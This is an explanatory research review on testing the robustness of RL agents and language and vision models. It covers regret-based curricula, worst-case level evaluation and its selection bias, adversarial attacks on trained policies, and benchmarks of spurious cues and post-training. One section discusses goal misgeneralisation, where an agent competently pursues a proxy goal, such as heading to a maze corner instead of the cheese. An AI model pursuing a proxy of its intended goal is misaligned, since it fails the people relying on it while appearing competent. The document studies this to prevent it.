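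$$\text{regret}(\pi,\theta)=U(\pi^*_\theta,\theta)-U(\pi,\theta)$$

where U is the expected reward and $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for that level. An impossible maze has no regret, because no policy could do better. The agent tries to minimise its highest regret, so the problem has the same min–max form as DRO. If the two sides reach an equilibrium, the agent's regret is bounded on every level. However, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that earlier UED methods do not guarantee reaching one.

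The best policy is usually unknown, so most methods estimate regret. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested the two most common estimates on JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot steers around obstacles using distance readings. Neither estimate reliably identified the levels that the agent solved only sometimes. On average, agents already succeeded in 84% to 97% of their attempts at the levels that existing methods had stored for training.

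Sampling For Learnability (SFL) scores each level as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on that level. The score is highest at p = 0.5 and zero for levels that the agent always or never solves.

### Hand-designed, random and worst levels

Earlier UED studies usually tested agents on a few hand-designed levels. Rutherford and colleagues object that such a set is arbitrary and doesn't test UED's main claim, which is that it makes agents robust on the worst levels that are still solvable. They propose another protocol:

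1. Generate 10,000 random levels in which the agent can reach the goal.
2. Let the agent play each level ten times.
3. Select the few per cent of levels with the lowest success rates.
4. Play those levels again and report the average success in the new episodes.

The result is the CVaR of success over levels. Without the replay, a single try per level would only rank agents by their average success or leave them tied, as the theorem of Hu and colleagues implies.

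In Minigrid, a collection of small mazes, most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed levels. They also solved nearly all the random levels, with SFL slightly ahead. SFL clearly beat every other method on the worst levels. In JaxNav with one robot, the methods were again close on random levels, and SFL led on the worst ones. No other method usable in practice matched it on both the hand-designed and the worst levels. In XLand-Minigrid, where the task's rules also vary, SFL led on both the ordinary evaluation set and the worst levels.

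The CVaR test therefore did not reverse these rankings. It separated methods that looked nearly equal on average because they solved almost every level.

Rutherford and colleagues also trained an agent on the solvable levels with the highest failure rates, using an oracle to identify which levels were solvable. Failure rate on solvable levels is close to true regret. This agent matched SFL on both the hand-designed and the worst levels, so the problem with existing methods seems to be their estimates of regret. Monette and colleagues later found something similar with the same protocol. In Minigrid, where they could compute regret exactly, their regret-based method did far better than all others on the worst levels. In their two other environments, the CVaR results roughly matched the ordinary ones. They left out JaxNav with one robot because its scores were already close to the maximum.

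The worst levels in this protocol are only the worst that the level generator produces. When Rutherford and colleagues halved the maximum number of walls in Minigrid, all the methods performed very similarly, even on their worst levels. But when the researchers halved the maximum share of obstacles in JaxNav, SFL kept a clear lead.

### Why the agent must play its worst levels again

A level can end up among the worst because it is hard or because the agent was unlucky on it. The effect of luck can be large. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) simulated 2,000 levels, each with a true success rate of 0.5 and four tries. The apparent success rate on the worst quarter was 0.19.

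The binomial distribution explains this number. With four tries at even odds, an agent has no successes on 1/16 of the levels and exactly one on 4/16. The worst quarter therefore contains all the levels with no successes, and levels with one success make up the remaining 3/16:

$$\frac{\frac{1}{16}\times 0+\frac{3}{16}\times\frac14}{\frac14}=\frac{3}{16}\approx 0.19$$

These levels are no harder than the others, so new episodes on them should give about 0.5, and in the simulation they gave 0.49. Gilewicz and colleagues therefore use cross-fitting. They rank the levels on one pass of four episodes and score the selected ones on another, then swap the passes and average the results. Li and colleagues split their data for the same reason when they estimate the worst subpopulation.

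Ten tries per level reduce the bias but do not remove it. If the true success rate were 0.5 on every level, a single pass of ten tries would give an estimated success rate of about 0.30 for the worst quarter of levels and only 0.09 for the worst 1%. The bias is largest for the smallest groups of levels, which are of interest when studying rare failures.

A single pass can also produce a low worst-case score when the levels barely differ in difficulty. After domain randomisation, W01-TEK, one of the robots in the study, succeeded in 84.5% of episodes on random levels and 84.6% on its cross-fitted worst quarter. Either the levels were about equally hard or four tries were too few to identify the hard ones. If they were equally hard, a single pass would have given a score of about 62% for the worst quarter.

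Replaying the apparent worst levels removes the bad luck from their scores, but bad luck still affects which levels are selected. Suppose a quarter of the levels have a true success rate of 25% and the rest have 75%. After four tries each, the apparent worst quarter will include some of the easier levels and miss some of the harder ones. A single pass would give a success rate of about 20% for that quarter and a replay about 37%, compared with 25% for the true worst quarter. The replay accurately measures the selected levels but overestimates success on the true worst quarter. More tries per level would bring both estimates closer to 25%.

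### Comparing agents on the same levels

The CVaR test evaluates each agent on its own worst levels, so the test set differs between agents. A better score means that an agent does better on its worst levels than another agent does on its own, but it doesn't show which agent does better on any particular level.

Rutherford and colleagues therefore add a head-to-head comparison. They calculate each method's success rate on each of the 10,000 levels, averaged over training seeds, and plot one method's rates against another's. In JaxNav with one robot, both methods in each pair solved many levels almost every time. On the other levels, SFL's success rate was generally higher than each rival's, so its lead in the CVaR test was not just a result of the agents facing different levels.

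Chance also affects these comparisons. Gilewicz and colleagues, with 40 episodes per level for each method, calculate how far apart two identical methods would appear. If both succeed half the time, their measured rates differ by about 9 points on a typical level. Each method also comes out ahead on about 45% of levels, so a count of wins means little unless it is compared with that figure.

The count can also favour the less robust agent. Suppose A always solves 90 of 100 levels and never solves the other ten, while B has an 85% success rate on all 100. A wins on 90 levels, but its success rate on its worst ten is 0%, compared with 85% for B. Averaging over seeds also hides training runs that failed completely. The head-to-head comparison is therefore useful alongside CVaR but can't replace it.

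### Fourteen curricula on five robots

Gilewicz and colleagues compared 14 training methods on five simulated four-legged robots, with five seeds each. Eight numbers, including slope and stair height, describe each level's terrain. One test set contained random levels at a quarter of the full difficulty. A second contained seven structured terrains absent from training, including stairs, trenches and waves.

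The table gives success rates in per cent for six of the methods on two robots. Easy randomisation is domain randomisation on nearly flat levels. The terrain curriculum moves a robot to harder terrain when it succeeds and to easier terrain when it doesn't get far. ACCEL stores levels with high estimated scores and edits them to make new ones, and ACCEL-LP scores levels by how much the agent has recently improved on them. SFL here is an approximation that stores levels differently.

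| Method | Go1, random | Go1, worst quarter | Go1, new terrain | Barkour, random | Barkour, worst quarter | Barkour, new terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 34.9 | 27.4 | 30.2 | 20.9 | 13.4 | 22.3 |
| Easy randomisation | 61.6 | 60.4 | 38.6 | 59.5 | 48.4 | 28.3 |
| Terrain curriculum | 62.3 | 60.9 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 51.9 | 42.8 |
| SFL | 45.1 | 39.9 | 40.5 | 31.1 | 19.4 | 45.2 |
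| ACCEL | 53.7 | 50.1 | 45.1 | 54.7 | 45.4 | 38.3 |
| ACCEL-LP | 64.0 | 63.7 | 40.4 | 59.0 | 49.2 | 30.1 |

On Barkour, the 14 methods ranked almost the same on their own worst quarter of the random levels as on all of them. Only two neighbouring methods changed places, and two others tied. The ranking changed much more on the new terrain, where SFL rose from ninth to first and easy randomisation fell from third to eleventh. For three of the five robots, the best method on random levels was not the best on new terrain. Testing on the worst random levels was therefore a poor substitute for testing on a different kind of terrain.

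Some failures on Go1 had little to do with terrain. The test also gives the robot random commands, and some combinations of speed and turning prevent even a robot that follows them perfectly from travelling far enough to succeed. This limits success to about 70%, so the best scores on random levels are close to the maximum. The limit may also explain why the leading methods did almost as well on their worst quarter as on average.

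Domain randomisation did badly even on levels of full difficulty, which are the levels it trains on. On Go1, it solved 3.9% of them, compared with 13.2% for easy randomisation and 19.1% for the terrain curriculum. In supervised learning, ERM should have the advantage on its own training distribution. Domain randomisation probably lacks that advantage here because a robot that keeps falling on difficult terrain learns very little. Part of a curriculum's lead may therefore come from faster learning, not from robustness to a shift. Easy randomisation is a useful baseline because it has no adversary. Success rates on Go1 and Barkour were still rising when training stopped, so longer training could change the ranking.

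No method was best for every robot and test set. In each case, the study's top group contains the method with the highest average and every method not significantly worse. The terrain curriculum was in 13 of the 20 top groups, ACCEL in 11 and domain randomisation in none. This criterion can favour methods whose results vary widely between seeds. On W01-TEK's random levels, where the best method averaged 91.2%, the top group included a method that averaged 70.3% with a standard deviation of 26.4 points between seeds, but excluded easy randomisation, which averaged 90.2% with a standard deviation of 0.7.

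### Levels that separate the goal from a proxy

Sampling more levels does not help much if the ones an agent fails on are very rare. Suppose an agent solves every level except those of one kind. If 1% of levels are of that kind, a sample of 10,000 contains about 100 of them, and the agent's success rate on its worst 1% of sampled levels is close to zero. If only 0.01% are of that kind, the sample contains about one, and the agent's success rate on its worst 1% is about 99%.

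Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied levels of this kind in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). In one of their tasks, a mouse in a maze gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese is usually in the top left corner during training, and this spurious correlation could lead an agent to learn to go to the corner instead. That proxy goal earns the same reward in most training levels but fails when the cheese is elsewhere. An agent that competently follows such a proxy in new situations shows goal misgeneralisation.

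They prove two results for rewards scaled so that a level's total lies between 0 and 1. If a is the share of training levels that separate the goal from the proxy, a policy that always follows the proxy loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most a. Training that accepts any policy within ε of the best average may therefore accept this one when a is no larger than ε.

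Training that minimises the highest regret avoids this weakness. If the policy can observe the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. Any policy within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on any mixture of levels used for testing. This assumes that the adversary can find the separating levels and that the reward is correct in them.

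Abdel Sadek and colleagues then varied the share of separating levels in training from 0.001% to 10% and tested the agents only on such levels. They compared domain randomisation with two regret-based methods: one that replays high-regret levels from a store, and ACCEL, which also edits them. Each regret-based method used either an estimate of regret from the agent's past results or the exact value.

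| Task | Domain randomisation fails below | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually in the corner | about 10% | All versions succeed at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese usually on a dish | about 1% | Succeeds at some lower shares |
| Collecting keys to open chests | about 10% | ACCEL with exact regret succeeds at every share tested; with estimated regret, it does worse than domain randomisation |

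ACCEL with exact regret succeeded on all three tasks, even when only 0.001% of training levels separated the goal from the proxy. But exact regret requires a program that solves each level, which is rarely available outside simple mazes. In the task with keys, training levels usually have few keys and many chests, while the separating levels have many keys and few chests. Agents rarely achieved a high reward on the separating levels by chance, so ACCEL with estimated regret underestimated the best possible reward on them and chose the wrong levels.

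The regret-based methods can find separating levels only if the training distribution contains them or ACCEL's edits can create them. So their advantage depends on access to the relevant shift during training, much as Group DRO's depends on knowing the groups.

This test is well specified for its purpose because every level is meant to separate the two goals. Some levels are unsolvable, but agents trained only on separating levels show the highest score to expect. The study did not test SFL, which scores levels by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. SFL might miss separating levels, because a mouse that always goes to the corner never succeeds when the cheese is elsewhere, so both p and the score are zero.

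### Why one adversary is not enough

An adversary can also attack a trained agent, for example by slightly altering the agent's observations. The strongest attacks are themselves trained, and their strength depends on settings such as the learning rate. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) tested six defences against 432 configurations of one attack. The strongest 5% of configurations, about 22 for each defence, overlapped little between defences. Tuning an attack against one agent and reusing it on others therefore tends to make the others look more robust than they are.

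The kind of attack also matters. The table shows the lowest rewards of two defences on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, under three kinds of attack, each with hundreds of configurations. Advis is the study's own method.

| Defence | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 | 1,624 |
| Advis | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 | 2,155 |

Advis has a better worst case than PA-ATLA over all three attacks, but a researcher who used only SA-RL would conclude that PA-ATLA was more than twice as good. Taking the minimum over many attacks can introduce the same selection bias as picking an agent's worst levels, but Andam and colleagues ran each attack for 1,000 episodes, which should keep the bias small.

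Averaging over the attacks could have hidden severe failures. In a comparison of five agents under the 432 configurations, both the mean and the median ranked first an agent whose reward collapsed under some attacks, ahead of one whose reward never did. CVaR over the attacks is more informative, but the ranking can depend on the share of worst attacks included. On Walker2d, Advis did better than a defence called SA-Reg on the worst 1% to 2% of attacks but worse on larger shares up to 10%. Andam and colleagues recommend a small share where rare failures are unacceptable and a larger one where performance against a wider range of attacks also matters.

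## Language and vision-language models tested on variants and misleading cues

Researchers can list every level that an agent has trained on in a simulator, but outsiders have no such list for a large language model, and even its developer could hardly describe data collected from much of the web. This leaves "held-out" and "out-of-distribution" without a clear meaning. Even a question written yesterday may closely resemble one in the training data, and whole domains can appear there too, as the drawings in CLIP's web images showed. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* that nobody can annotate data on this scale for every possible spurious feature, so the method used for CelebA, which starts from a table of labelled attributes, is impractical.

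Even without a description of the original training data, researchers can compare a model's answers to several versions of one question, or add a known cue during a later stage of training.

### A score that needs sixteen right answers

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. Its 544 text and image questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

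As Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, a model earns credit for a family only if four attempts at each of its four questions are all correct. If $p_j$ is the chance of a right answer to question j and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing the family is

$$p_1^4\,p_2^4\,p_3^4\,p_4^4$$

The exam's score is the average over families. Each model answered every question six times, so there are 15 ways to pick four of its six answers. The standard estimator for such scores gives a question with five right answers out of six a credit of 5/15, because only five of those picks contain no mistake. One wrong answer among a family's 24 therefore cuts the family's credit from 1 to 1/3.

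The five best of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on both measures, with 97.8% and 92.4%. The other four scored at least 80.5% on families, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 73.7%. The stricter family score didn't change the winner, but it widened the range among the top five from about 2 points to 12. The worst-level test for agents in small mazes had a similar effect.

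A model that gets more answers right can still pass fewer families, because the family score also depends on where the mistakes fall. Suppose model A gets 98% of answers right, with mistakes scattered at random. It would pass 0.98¹⁶, or 72%, of the families. Model B always fails one question in 12% of the families and makes no other mistakes. It gets 97% of answers right but passes 88% of the families. Astra's mistakes must also be quite concentrated, since scattered ones would have given it a family score of about 70%.

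The exam also measures whether a model can solve a family at all within four tries, which separates these two kinds of failure. All five leaders reached 100% on that measure, so unlike model B, they could solve every family, but not consistently. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the models, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

A model with a low family score may still be as reliable as a person. The human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, and someone with that accuracy whose errors fell at random would pass only about 21% of the families. Small gaps between models are also uncertain, because with 136 families, the standard error is about 2 points for a score of 92% and 3 points for a score of 80%.

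### Building a test from past failures

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. With 20 tries in total, a question that each model answers correctly 98% of the time would still pass this filter one time in three, so the exam can include nearly solved questions as well as ones that models often get wrong. But it leaves out easy questions that all five models got right every time, so its scores overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general.

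The filter for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, was much stricter. According to the University of Sydney (2026), the exam's makers rejected every question that a leading model could answer. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that the models failed about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempted submissions, and that 2,500 questions made it into the exam. The best model scored 8.3% at launch. The score was this low largely because of the filter, since models will do badly on questions chosen because they failed them, however much else they know. The top score had reached 48.4% by February 2026 and has risen since. Some of that rise is progress, but later models also had an advantage because the questions were not selected against them.

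A filter of this kind can change a ranking if the models used in it have unusual weaknesses. It matters less if all models fail on the same things, which evidence suggests they often do. On tasks that at least five models failed in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, a median of 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed the same 461 of 2,876 questions in each of three runs.

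Humanity's First Exam guards against faulty questions by requiring at least three of four human raters to answer each original question correctly.

Models still differ in their weak points. On *HumanSightBench*, GPT-6 Astra was stronger than Qwen-3.8-Max overall but weaker on colour perception. A test built from Astra's mistakes would probably contain too many colour questions and make Qwen look better than it is. This will matter for later versions of Humanity's First Exam. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites people to submit everyday questions that today's models still get wrong, and the models they use to find those questions will start at a disadvantage.

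### Misleading cues in ordinary images

SpuriVerse, the benchmark that Yang, Lee and colleagues built, shows how large this disadvantage can be. It tests whether models that answer questions about images rely on misleading cues, such as an umbrella in a sunny scene when the question is about the weather. They collected the cues in five steps:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and kept the 11,225 it got wrong.
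2. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious correlation and named the likely cue. Human reviewers accepted 194.
3. For each accepted error, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without.
4. An image generator made ten pictures of each scene.
5. They kept a cue if it lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 points.

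This left 124 cues, each with one original image and ten synthetic ones. The last step compares pictures with and without the cue, which makes the collection more than a list of hard questions. But with ten pictures in each group, a 30-point gap is a difference of only three pictures. If a cue had no effect and the three models each guessed right half the time, independently, at least one of them would show such a gap about a third of the time. Even if every rejected cue had no effect, chance would account for only about 37 of the 124 cues kept, so most of them probably have a real effect.

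The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of the 15 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Original misleading images | Synthetic misleading images | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
| Llama-3.2 11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

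GPT-4o ties for last place on the original images, which it got wrong when the researchers were selecting them. It ranks third on the synthetic images and second on ordinary images. Its last place therefore reflects this selection more than any particular vulnerability to misleading cues.

Llama-3.2 11B ranks only twelfth on ordinary images but ties for first on the original images. Its score there is still below random guessing, so it should not be called robust. A model whose mistakes differ from GPT-4o's has an advantage on a set of GPT-4o's mistakes, just as unusual models do on the subsets that OODSelect finds. The synthetic images give a fairer ranking, although the last selection step also used them.

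### What fine-tuning on misleading images costs

Yang and colleagues then split the data by type of cue, fine-tuning two models on some cues and testing them on others. All 11 images for a cue share one question and one correct answer. With a split by image, a model could have memorised that the answer to the umbrella question is "sunny" without learning anything about misleading cues.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, misleading | Qwen, ordinary | Llama, misleading | Llama, ordinary |
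|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 73.4 |
| Ordinary images | 34.4 | 79.8 | 48.8 | 71.2 |
| Original misleading images | 45.6 | 81.4 | 59.2 | 66.5 |
| Synthetic misleading images | 78.4 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 56.8 |
| Synthetic misleading and ordinary images | 64.8 | 74.5 | 71.2 | 64.7 |

Training on synthetic misleading images more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on unseen cues but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by 14 points. The fine-tuned version is better overall only if more than 14/(14 + 43.2), or about 24%, of the images are misleading. The threshold for Llama is 30%. SpuriVerse's selection steps yielded 124 confirmed misleading images out of 55,911, or 0.2%. The true share must be higher, because the search covered only GPT-4o's errors, but it would have to be about a hundred times higher for the fine-tuned Qwen to be more accurate than the original on a random sample.

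Yang and colleagues suggest that part of the models' accuracy on ordinary images comes from shortcuts that fine-tuning removes. The models may instead have learned a new shortcut. The cue suggests a wrong answer in every misleading training image, so a model could learn to avoid the most obvious answer. That would raise accuracy on unseen cues and lower it on ordinary images, which is the pattern in the table. Testing the fine-tuned models on the matching synthetic images without a cue, where the obvious answer is right, would help distinguish these explanations.

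The trade-off can be avoided. Fine-tuning on the original misleading images raised Qwen's accuracy on them by 10 points without lowering its accuracy on ordinary images, though the test had only about 25 misleading images and scores varied a lot between runs. A prompt warning of possible misleading features did better, raising accuracy on the original images from 16.1% to 41.9% for GPT-4o and from 37.9% to 51.6% for Qwen, while accuracy on ordinary images changed by no more than 2 points. Yang and colleagues consider prompting an unlikely general solution because even the best result is only 11 points above guessing, but someone who mostly handles ordinary images might well prefer it to fine-tuning.

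### Cues in 10% and 90% of the training examples

Outside researchers can control the last stage of a language model's training, so they can set how often a cue appears in the data used at that stage. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) does this for three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. KTO also learns from good and bad answers but doesn't need them in pairs.

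The researchers built nine training sets for arithmetic, questions about a document, and writing under constraints. A cue affected either 10% or 90% of the examples. In some sets, good answers always contained an unnecessary word or date. In others, the good answers covered only a narrow range, such as numbers from 1 to 5. They trained three sizes of Llama model on each set and tested them on a wider range of questions.

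The best method, by average accuracy over the three models, changed with the rate in three of the nine sets:

| Training set | Rate | SFT | DPO | KTO | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document questions, good answers all "no answer" | 10% | 46.5% | 30.9% | 30.7% | SFT |
| | 90% | 10.8% | 28.4% | 20.0% | DPO |
| Arithmetic, answers from 1 to 5 | 10% | 53.8% | 78.7% | 80.0% | KTO |
| | 90% | 64.3% | 77.9% | 75.1% | DPO |
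| Writing with a three-word vocabulary | 10% | 38.5% | 40.1% | 38.4% | DPO |
| | 90% | 32.9% | 37.1% | 39.9% | KTO |

The first reversal is the clearest. SFT fell from first to last, probably because a model trained to reproduce answers learns to write "no answer" when nearly all its training examples have that answer. The new order was nearly the same for all three model sizes, with DPO first each time. The arithmetic reversal is small but also appears at every size. In the writing task, the best method changed only for the largest model.

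In several of the other six sets, the cue could do little harm. A correct arithmetic solution can easily contain "the" or "in", so a model can follow that cue and still get the sum right. All three methods scored slightly higher there at 90% than at 10%. Two of the writing tasks were so hard that average accuracy was between 0% and 13%, too low to rank the methods reliably.

DPO may also be less robust than its stable accuracy suggests. Its accuracy on the document questions stayed between 28% and 31% in all eight combinations of cue and rate, which could happen if training had barely changed the model. DPO made one pass through the data, while SFT made three at a learning rate almost seven times as high. Testing each model before this training and comparing the two methods at several learning rates would show whether DPO resists the cue or just learns less from the data.

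### Preference training for the worst group

SFT, DPO and KTO all minimise an average loss, so Shuieh and colleagues compared three kinds of ordinary training. A group-robust version of DPO would put its loss into the Group DRO formula instead. For a prompt x with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the DPO loss is

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

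Here $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities of an answer under the trained model and the starting model, σ is the logistic function, and β is a scaling constant.

The groups could be different kinds of users, or pairs with and without a cue. For example, in the "no answer" set at 90%, the group to protect would be the 10% of pairs with a real answer. It is an open question how the robust version would rank against standard DPO on these tasks, and the ranking might again depend on whether it is based on average or worst-group accuracy.

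Worst-group loss is also harder to interpret for preferences than for bird photographs, because people often disagree about which answer is better. Suppose 90% of the users in one group prefer the same answer to a typical question, but only 60% do in another. Even a perfect model of their preferences would have a loss of 0.33 on the first group and 0.67 on the second, while a model that gives both answers equal probability has a loss of 0.69 on both. The second group therefore almost always determines the worst-group loss, so a model that has learned almost nothing about the first group can have the same worst-group loss as one that fits it perfectly.

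Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss would remove this distortion, just as regret keeps an adversary from choosing impossible mazes. That loss is hard to know in practice, but repeated judgements of the same pairs of answers would help estimate how much the users in each group disagree.
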